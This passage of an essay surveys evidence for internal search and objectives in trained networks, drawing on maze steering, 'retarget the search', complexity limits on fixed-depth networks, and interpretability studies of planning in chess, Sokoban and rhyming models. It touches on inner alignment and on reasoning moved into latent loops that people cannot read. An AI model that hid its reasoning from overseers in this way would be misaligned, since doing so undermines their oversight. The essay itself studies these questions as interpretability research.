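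| Chess program with tree search | Reverse the evaluation of positions | It prefers different lines at every depth |

This test separates the classifier from the chess program, but the thermostat also passes. The test identifies systems with a target that the rest of the system works toward, whether or not they search.

### A maze network with a movable destination

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this on a trained network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network, one of the agents from Langosco and colleagues, is a feedforward network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

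Mini and colleagues first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after controlling for the length of the route. The team concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

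About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the location of the cheese. To check that the network uses them, the team replaced the 11 grids with those from another maze. The most probable move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore affect the mouse's moves mostly, though not only, by marking where the cheese is.

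Next, the team set a single activation in one grid to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to a chosen square, which gives a typical probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647. Editing all 11 grids raised it to 0.695.

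These are probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a direct ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were harder to target. Actually putting cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

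After the edit, the later layers produce moves that lead around the walls to a new place, so the network applies its route-finding ability to the new destination. The edit therefore does much more than exchange two class names. The experiment provides some of the best evidence that a trained network can have a target that affects its behavior and that researchers can decode and partly replace.

It is less clear that the target is an objective. The edited activation normally marks where the cheese is, so the edit may give the network a false belief about the cheese's location without changing its goal. Similarly, turning up a thermostat's dial or putting ice on its sensor can make it heat a room, but only the dial changes the target temperature. Another result from the same work supports this doubt. When the team subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese during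 a forward pass, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it did not see any. Adding the difference a second time did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

The corner is a slightly better candidate for a changed goal, since the mouse heads there even with no object in it. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Neither experiment found a component that scores possible destinations. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a 2026 presentation about a different network, likewise reports finding the network's plans and its model of how moves change the situation, but only "sort of a value function".

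### Retargeting the search

If advanced AI systems contain a replaceable target, people could make them safe by replacing it. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the system's general search process and its internal concept for what they want, such as "what the user intends", then make that concept the target of the search. This would remove the inner alignment problem, because people would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

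The proposal assumes that the system has usable concepts for such targets, and that it contains a search that can be given different ones. Rohin Shah thought the second assumption was probably false for the systems that matter. It is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and Shah found the arguments for it weak. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with good plans to compare, and changing the search's target wouldn't change how the model does that.

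Wentworth replied that a system can generate its shortcuts for each new problem. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the goal as a guide, wherever the goal is. People also seem to be retargetable. Wentworth listed tasks that one person had handled at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A general search would call itself on smaller problems, so researchers would need to change only the outermost target.

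Shah granted that a trained program could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a program. But Shah expected real systems to depend more on what they had learned about their particular tasks, with search in a minor role.

Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to support the doubt. Stockfish combines a search, which could be given another goal, with shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible, its estimates of which moves are promising would mislead the search, and its stored endgame results would be useless. The reply was that a generally capable AI must already handle many kinds of task, so its methods can't be this specialized, and that a retargeted system could do well enough even if it became less efficient.

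Shah's doubt seems well founded for a network trained on one narrow task, while Wentworth's picture is more plausible for a system that people give new tasks every day. Such a system may still do these tasks as a means to something else, as an employee does, so its accepting instructions doesn't show that anyone can change its outermost target.

Stockfish also shows that retargetability can't be a requirement for optimization, since the program plainly searches for winning moves. A commenter in another discussion suggested a milder condition, that having an optimizer for one goal should help someone build an optimizer for another. Stockfish meets this condition, because a programmer could keep the search and replace the shortcuts. A classifier meets it less clearly, because its features are often useful for recognizing other things but don't include a procedure for pursuing a goal.

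### Goals without scores

All of this assumes that an objective assigns scores. *On Goal-Models*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that an agent's goal may be more like a model of how it wants the world to be. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of the ideal cathedral and work toward it without being able to score every other building. This resembles control in Demski's sense, which also needs no explicit objective. The essay describes the idea as "fairly inchoate" and offers no test for finding such a model inside a network.

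A system can use a target that people can read and change without containing a function that scores outcomes. A thermostat, for example, has a set temperature but no function that scores temperatures. A commenter on the essay gave an example from machine learning, the decision transformer, which learns to predict what players do in recorded games. To make it play well, a user tells it that the player eventually wins and has it predict the next action. It contains no reward function, and there may be no way to get it to estimate how likely the win is. A researcher looking inside it for a score would find none, but requesting a different outcome can change how it plays.

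## Whether a fixed number of layers rules optimization out

If a network without loops couldn't optimize at all, nobody would need to look for a search or an objective inside it. A short argument leads to this conclusion:

1. To optimize is to repeat a procedure until some condition holds.
2. A feedforward network runs each of its layers once and repeats nothing.
3. Therefore a feedforward network can't optimize.

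This would settle the cases of the image classifier and the chess network without any experiments, but neither premise holds up well.

### Unrolling a loop

A network can't run one layer twice, but several of its layers can each carry out the same step, as in the six-layer network that finds √2 by Newton's method. This works for any loop with a known maximum length. The network can't stop early, but extra layers do little harm if the step leaves a finished answer unchanged, as Newton's step does with √2. With too few layers, the answer is less exact. A network that starts with the interval from 1 to 2 and halves it at every stage locates √2 to within a millionth after 20 stages.

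If one step takes p weights, a recurrent network needs p weights however often it repeats the step, while a feedforward network needs Tp weights for T steps because each repetition needs its own copy. Training also has to find every copy separately, because improving the step in one layer doesn't improve it in the next. The need for separate copies is one reason that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives for expecting heuristics instead of a clean search. A commenter replied that each layer does many things at once, so it may have room for a copy of a step that helps with many tasks. One of the essay's authors still thought that the network could use the space better, but was very uncertain.

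The copies are probably easier to learn when each is useful alone. A single Newton step improves the estimate, so gradient descent can train one layer to perform it before any other layer does. An early step of a tree search, however, may be useless until later layers use its results.

### Trying every candidate at once

A network can also avoid repetition by working on many candidates in parallel. One reader of the 2019 paper asked how large a network would have to be to carry out a simple search program. Given a number n, the program tries each whole number k below n^0.7 in turn to find the one whose square leaves the largest remainder when divided by n. For n = 2³⁰, about a billion, there are 2²¹ candidates, or about 2.1 million.

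With one stage per candidate, the unrolled network would be 2.1 million stages deep. But no remainder depends on any other, so a network can compute them all at once and then compare them in pairs, keeping the larger of each pair, until one is left after 21 rounds. This network is fairly shallow but extremely wide, because it needs 2.1 million copies of the part that computes a remainder. A loop would store that part's weights only once, but it would still have to compute all 2.1 million remainders.

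A network that runs this loop must grow in proportion to n^0.7, and therefore exponentially in the number of digits of n, but the task has a shortcut. As k increases, the remainder of k² divided by n rises until k² reaches a multiple of n, then drops and starts to rise again, so only the last k before a drop can be the best. Since k² stays below n^1.4, it reaches only about n^0.4 multiples of n, and the last k before the m-th multiple is the largest whole number below √(mn).

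| n | Candidates in the loop (n^0.7) | Candidates with the shortcut (n^0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 128 | 16 |
| 2²⁰ | 16,384 | 256 |
| 2³⁰ | 2.1 million | 4,096 |
| 2⁶⁰ | 4.4 trillion | 16.8 million |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 trillion |

We therefore can't tell from the length of a loop how large a network must be to do the same task. But the shortcut's size also grows exponentially, and no network could hold one that needs a trillion copies of a component.

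### Optimizing by formula

Some problems can be solved without a loop or a long list of candidates. The same reader proposed training a network to take in a polynomial P and output the x between 0 and 1 at which P(x) is largest, and couldn't imagine a network learning to do this well without some sort of search or optimization. For a quadratic, P(x) = ax² + bx + c, the best x is 0, 1 or −b/(2a), so the network only has to calculate one fraction and compare at most three values. Longer formulas exist up to degree five, because the slope of such a polynomial has degree four at most. There is no general formula from degree six on, but a network could evaluate P at 1,000 evenly spaced points in parallel and choose the best.

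The first premise is therefore false if optimizing means reliably finding the best answer. If it means improving an answer by repetition, the premise is true, but the argument then excludes feedforward networks largely by definition.

### The knapsack prediction

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* expected networks trained on small knapsack problems to learn heuristics instead of the standard solution, dynamic programming, which fills in a table. Let V(i, c) be the highest value one can pack from the first i items with a weight limit of c. If item i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, then

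V(i, c) = the larger of V(i − 1, c) and vᵢ + V(i − 1, c − wᵢ),

where the second option is available only if the item fits. Suppose item A weighs 3 and is worth 5, while B and C each weigh 2 and are worth 3.

| Items considered | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

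With a limit of 4, the best choice is B and C, worth 6. A common heuristic is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first, but this gives A, worth only 5. Problems like this one can expose a network that relies on the heuristic.

Each row depends only on the row above it, and a network can compute a whole row in parallel, so it needs only one stage per item. It doesn't need more layers than the weight limit has units, which was the condition under which one commenter expected it to learn this method. Depth alone therefore gives little reason to expect the prediction to hold for small problems. One of the essay's authors had already trained small networks to study how they optimize, but hadn't found time to interpret them, and nobody seems to have tested the knapsack prediction directly since.

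### What one pass can compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much time or hardware a problem requires, gives a more exact account of the limits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys work comparing transformers with circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates. The class of problems that matters most here is TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits of some constant depth can solve it for every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can have any number of inputs.

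Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ in one pass, if it stores its numbers with a precision of about log n bits for an input of n tokens. This limit still allows a good deal of optimization. TC⁰ circuits can add, multiply and sort, so they can score a list of candidates by a simple formula and pick the best, if the list isn't too long.

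Networks with a fixed number of layers seem unable to do work in which each step needs the result of the one before. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a problem about A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a list of these rearrangements, and the answer is their combined effect, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Following five cups through a series of shuffles is the same kind of problem.

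He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write down the combined rearrangement after each item on the list. These models solved the problem at every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without notes did well on short lists but fell to chance on longer ones, though models with more layers could handle longer lists. The problem involves no objective and no candidates, so the experiment shows a limit on serial work rather than on optimization itself.

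The theory also concerns growing inputs, which makes it hard to apply to a particular network. A classifier of 100-by-100-pixel pictures always gets the same amount of input, so the theorem rules out nothing for it. A reply on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) pointed out that even networks that count as shallow today have hundreds of layers. That is a lot for the A₅ problem, because a network could combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 items and 18 for about 260,000, roughly the longest input that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example for real models. A network with a hundred layers might therefore have enough depth for every list it can accept, if training could find this method.

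### What chain-of-thought adds

The notes in this experiment are a simple case of chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a chain of T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence.

The gain depends on the length of the chain. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), chains that grow with the logarithm of the input length help only modestly, while chains that grow in proportion to the input length are enough for a large family of problems that includes the A₅ problem. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites another result by Merrill and Sabharwal, which shows that if the chain can be as long as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve all the problems in P and no others. P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve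 in a number of steps bounded by such a power. One of the hardest problems in P is linear programming, which means finding the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities. So a model can solve this standard optimization problem exactly with a long enough chain, but probably can't solve it in general in a single pass.

These results describe what a network could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about models that learn from short examples and are then given longer ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, even a transformer with chain-of-thought can learn only tasks within TC⁰ in this way. A model may still learn a harder task up to some fixed length.

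Experiments on ordinary tasks also suggest that the written steps matter. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of school mathematics problems with intermediate steps and 5.2% when trained to answer without them. He et al. erased the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models on two collections of competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. These results are weaker evidence than the A₅ experiment, because a finished chain often states the answer, and nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on these problems.

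### Which assumptions still stand

Some of these limits are theorems, and others depend on conjectures. The distinction matters more since October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many claims about the difficulty of optimization relied.

| Claim | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC⁰ | None | Proved |
| One pass can't solve the A₅ problem at all lengths | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Unproved, but standard |
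| The same, if numbers have a constant number of bits | None | Proved |
| Long chains can solve problems that one pass can't | TC⁰ ≠ P | Unproved, but follows from TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Trying all groups of k is close to the best way to find a clique | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption refuted, claim open |
| No fast method finds large cliques in every network of friends | P ≠ NP | Unproved |

The class NC¹ contains TC⁰. The depth of NC¹ circuits may grow in proportion to log n, but each gate has at most two inputs. The A₅ problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, so it lies outside TC⁰ only if the two classes differ. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of theoretical problems that an OpenAI model had settled by October 7, does not include a proof that they differ.

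With a constant number of bits, the relevant class is AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They can't solve the A₅ problem either, because a circuit that solved it could also detect an odd number of ones if every 1 were replaced with a rearrangement that undoes itself when repeated and every 0 with one that changes nothing.

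Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n/√(log n). Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis had implied a limit on finding cliques, groups of people who are all friends with one another. Trying every group of k people among n takes about n^k steps, and under the hypothesis no method could do much better. Fortnow adds that such consequences may still be true, and that the algorithm gives no new result for Subset Sum, the special case of the knapsack problem in which every item's value equals its weight.

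The refutation removes support for the idea that hard optimization requires checking nearly all the candidates, but it doesn't affect the limits on a single pass, which concern circuit depth. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes an older conjecture, from 1990, as a replacement that remains plausible. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) instead seeks bounds that need no conjecture. Such bounds are far beyond current methods for computation in general but possible for restricted models.

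P ≠ NP is also still open, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of network weights fails on a problem like finding cliques. Even if P ≠ NP were proved, Fortnow notes, neural networks might work well on the cases people care about. A worst-case theorem can't show that a network fails to optimize on the inputs it receives.

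### The model and its loop

A language model that reads its own output is part of a loop, which the model can end by producing a stop token. If a model looks for √2 by writing down guesses and checking their squares, the text contains candidates and evaluations, and each evaluation affects the next guess, so this is a search by the 2019 standard. A single pass through the network may only compare or average two numbers, so the optimizer is the whole system, made up of the model and the program that feeds its output back to it.

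The loop makes room for long serial searches, but it doesn't guarantee that the system optimizes. A model that writes down the state of five cups after every shuffle also runs in a loop, but it isn't choosing between options. When a task exceeds the limits of a single pass, the model has to write its intermediate results into the text. He and colleagues stress that their theorems don't require this text to be honest or readable to people.

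Looped transformers repeat computation inside the model by running the same block of layers several times before they produce a token, so training has to find the repeated step only once. Latent-reasoning models feed intermediate results back as vectors instead of words. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) aims to move the steps of a written chain into such loops, where people could no longer simply read them.

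A model that always loops eight times is still a network of fixed depth, so it remains within TC⁰. This is why the limit described by He and colleagues also covers latent reasoners. The number of loops has to grow with the length of the input to exceed that limit, but it can grow slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that logarithmic growth is enough for the family of problems that includes A₅. For example, a block that combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs needs 7 loops for 128 rearrangements and 10 for 1,024.

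*Clarifying mesa-optimization* acknowledged that its arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent, and looped models do weaken its argument about space. Looped models differ from the energy-based models whose designers wrote both the loop and the rule that every step should lower the energy. In a looped transformer, people write the loop, but training determines what the repeated block does. The block might improve a candidate answer on each pass or just keep track of the cups, and we can't tell which from the architecture alone.

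## Look-ahead and planning found inside trained networks

Architecture limits what a network can learn to compute, but finding out what it learned requires experiments on the trained network. Most of these experiments use networks that play chess or solve puzzles, where planning ought to help. A network that searches should represent candidate moves or plans, evaluate them by some objective, and revise its choice when a candidate turns out badly. Most of the experiments show only some of these steps.

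### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with a separate tree search, but the network can also play alone by choosing the move it gives the highest probability in one forward pass. Playing this way, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which makes it a real example of the chess network among the six test systems.

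In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a chess-playing transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Its tokens are the 64 squares, so each square has its own activations at every layer. The team collected about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning move that this network found and a smaller one missed. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook move is the third.

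To find out which squares matter, the team changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the changed position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

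Much of this information passes through one attention head in layer 12. A single number in that head sets how much information the first move's square receives from the third move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the right first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads link squares in the way a particular piece moves. The team blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where a rook would land on the third move, and did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

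A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

These results are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. They don't show that it compares different lines of play, because Jenner and colleagues looked only for the winning line. The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent is taking a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

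### Two lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move often affected the network's choice. A probe found the seventh move's square more often than in a random network, but its accuracy was low.

Cruz also chose 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is some evidence that the network evaluates a first move partly by what it leads to. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one winning line.

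The mechanism is less general than a tree search. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then attacked elsewhere. It seemed to work the same way whether this pattern began at the first move or the third. Within the pattern, it mattered more for checkmates than for other wins. Cruz concluded that the experiments are not enough to tell whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

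### Solutions the network finds and drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to find which move the same network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 after the eleventh layer and 2,268 at the output. The entropy of the move probabilities stayed about the same, while the ranking of the moves changed a lot. The network therefore gets much better at chess across its layers without narrowing its options, which is another reason not to treat narrowing as a sign of search.

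In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these "forgotten" puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

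The team concluded that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general collection, however, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which weakens this evidence. Chess puzzles often reward bold moves, so making the network bolder helps whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer. Better evidence is that in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feedforward step removed it.

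The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the right move and on the position after the move it had chosen. This output rated the first position higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. The network can therefore usually rank the two positions correctly when given both as inputs, but this ranking doesn't decide its move in the original forward pass. The agent in CoinRun showed a similar split between the part that scored situations and the part that acted.

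The network was trained to predict how often a tree search would visit each move, which makes it an amortized optimizer in Millidge's sense. On the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of that search's visits went to the right move, so the training objective did not cause the error. A tendency to favor safe moves, which works in most positions, is enough to explain the error without a different objective inside the network.

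### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays it well, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. It usually has three layers and runs them three times before every action. Its designers gave it no planning procedure. It learns only from rewards, getting one point for each box on a target, ten points for finishing, and a small penalty for every step.

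In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights. Making it wait six steps at the start of a level, with the board unchanged, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. Waiting more than 16 steps helped slightly less. On levels the network solved only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time.

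The trained network also gained extra time by often walking in a circle near the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of this early circling. When the researchers trained other copies that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those copies did so in place of much of the circling.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

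Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction, and another to predict how the agent would move. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation before the agent's first move. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

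The team then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to mark the long route. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. Both routes solve the level, so the interventions changed the agent's route without changing its goal.

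Bush and colleagues also found levels where the plan first followed a shorter route, then switched to a longer one when the first proved blocked. This looks like evaluation followed by revision, but the evidence was a set of examples rather than a measurement. In 2024, however, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. They tried and failed to find the value of each plan with a trained probe, and the amount of waiting a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions the search algorithm A\* would have examined.

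When they forced the network onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This is relevant to Flint's test of recovery from disturbance. Recovery is easier for this network than for a typical image classifier because this network receives the board again at every layer.

### How the network extends and abandons paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network's activations form 96 grids, or channels, with one number for each square. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a strong activation at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%,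 and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

A plan starts as short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets. In each round of computation, the weights extend these pieces by about one square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. The weights contain a partial transition model (a model of what each action leads to), because they continue a path onto the square a push would reach and stop it at a wall.

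When a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and weaken it, and another branch can then grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative activations at the walls positive. In one level, the plan then went straight through the wall. Across a larger set of cases, the change prevented a path from weakening 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in those for near moves. When several directions compete at a square, each suppresses the others until one is left.

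This answers much of the doubt raised in 2024. The network represents alternative pieces of a plan, drops those that fail, and switches to others because of that failure. The team found the same main components in four more networks it trained from different random starts.

The evidence for an objective is weaker. The team compared the strength of a path's activations to a value function, which estimates how much reward a choice will bring. The network does favor paths with stronger activations. But each step reduces the reward, so a longer path should have a lower value, and the activations don't reflect length. The network normally takes the shorter path because that path connects first. The team showed this in a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route. When they started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already planned, it chose the longer one. When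 the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

In a later version of the work, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the activations only as similar to a value function, yet conclude that the network proves that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network is the best example so far of a trained network that searches. Whether it meets the full 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents". The preference for short paths is built into the speed at which paths grow, much as Newton's method reduces an error that it never computes. The network probably qualifies on the looser reading, which requires only that one can work out the objective from the mechanism.

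The account also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### A transformer that works backward from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree is a set of 16 numbered points, or nodes, that branches out from a root. The network receives the connections in random order, a goal at the end of a branch, and the root. It must write the path from root to goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

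It does this by working backward from the goal. Suppose the connections are 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 3→6, and the goal is 6. The first layer stores each connection as a unit. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 6 and copies its starting point, 3. The third does the same for 3 and arrives at 1, the root, so the first step of the path must be to 3. Each later layer can climb one more level, so one forward pass can cover up to five levels.

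To test this account, the team replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that distance above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the network climbs the tree from several other nodes at the same time and joins the resulting pieces of path. When that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that checks whether the next nodes are the ends of branches.

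This feedforward network clearly has a separate copy of the same step in several layers, but it is a less clear case of search. Each node in a tree has only one node above it, so climbing from the goal never involves a choice. A program that started from the root would have to try different branches, but this network mostly avoids the need for candidates, just as elimination solves equations without trying possible solutions. Someone can still change the network's target, because the goal is part of the prompt.

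### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, so a model might reach the end of a line of verse without a rhyme that fits. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

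The model had therefore represented two candidate endings in advance, and at least one of them affected what it wrote. The experiment doesn't show how the model selected "rabbit". It might have compared how good a line each word would make, or "rabbit" might just have been more strongly associated with the text so far.

Later studies disagree about how general this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into a forward stage, which represents the goal word, and a backward stage, which chooses the words that lead up to it. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and more easily in larger models. But when they changed the activations at the line break, they found that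 only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. The other models still used the last word of the first line, which remained in their input, so they could choose a rhyme at the end of the second line without planning it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested the backward stage. In models with 8 to 14 billion weights, pushing the activations toward a new rhyme changed the rhyme. If the models were planning, they should also have changed the middle of the line to prepare for the new rhyme. But under the same push, the new middle led to the new rhyme about as often as the original middle did. When the push was removed and the new middle kept, the models returned to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence, because the first line still called for the old rhyme. Overall, these models can aim at a rhyme, but they seem to do little earlier in the line to prepare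 for it.

### Which parts of a search each study found

| Network | Candidates represented | Candidates evaluated | Objective used | Revision after evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Yes, up to two lines | Some evidence | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sokoban network | Yes, as pieces of path | Yes, at least for blocked paths | Partly | Yes |
| Tree transformer | One path, usually without alternatives | Only in the fallback | A goal node from the prompt | Not shown |
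| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, two rhymes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Representing several candidates is the easiest property to show and the least informative. An image classifier that assigns similar probabilities to "husky" and "wolf" also represents two candidates, but neither label has further consequences within its task, so it can choose from the animal's fur and ears without search. In the chess and Sokoban networks, the candidates do have consequences, such as the squares a rook could attack next or the wall at the end of a corridor, and these affect the choice.

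This contrast comes from the task, so it doesn't hold for every classifier. A classifier of solvable and unsolvable mazes could extend paths through a grid just as the Sokoban network does. Planning may not require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a feedforward residual network trained on Sokoban. The maze-solving agent with a movable destination is also feedforward and finds routes, although nobody has shown that it compares them.

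### Search or many heuristics

The main rival explanation is that these networks have learned many heuristics that together look like planning. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method.

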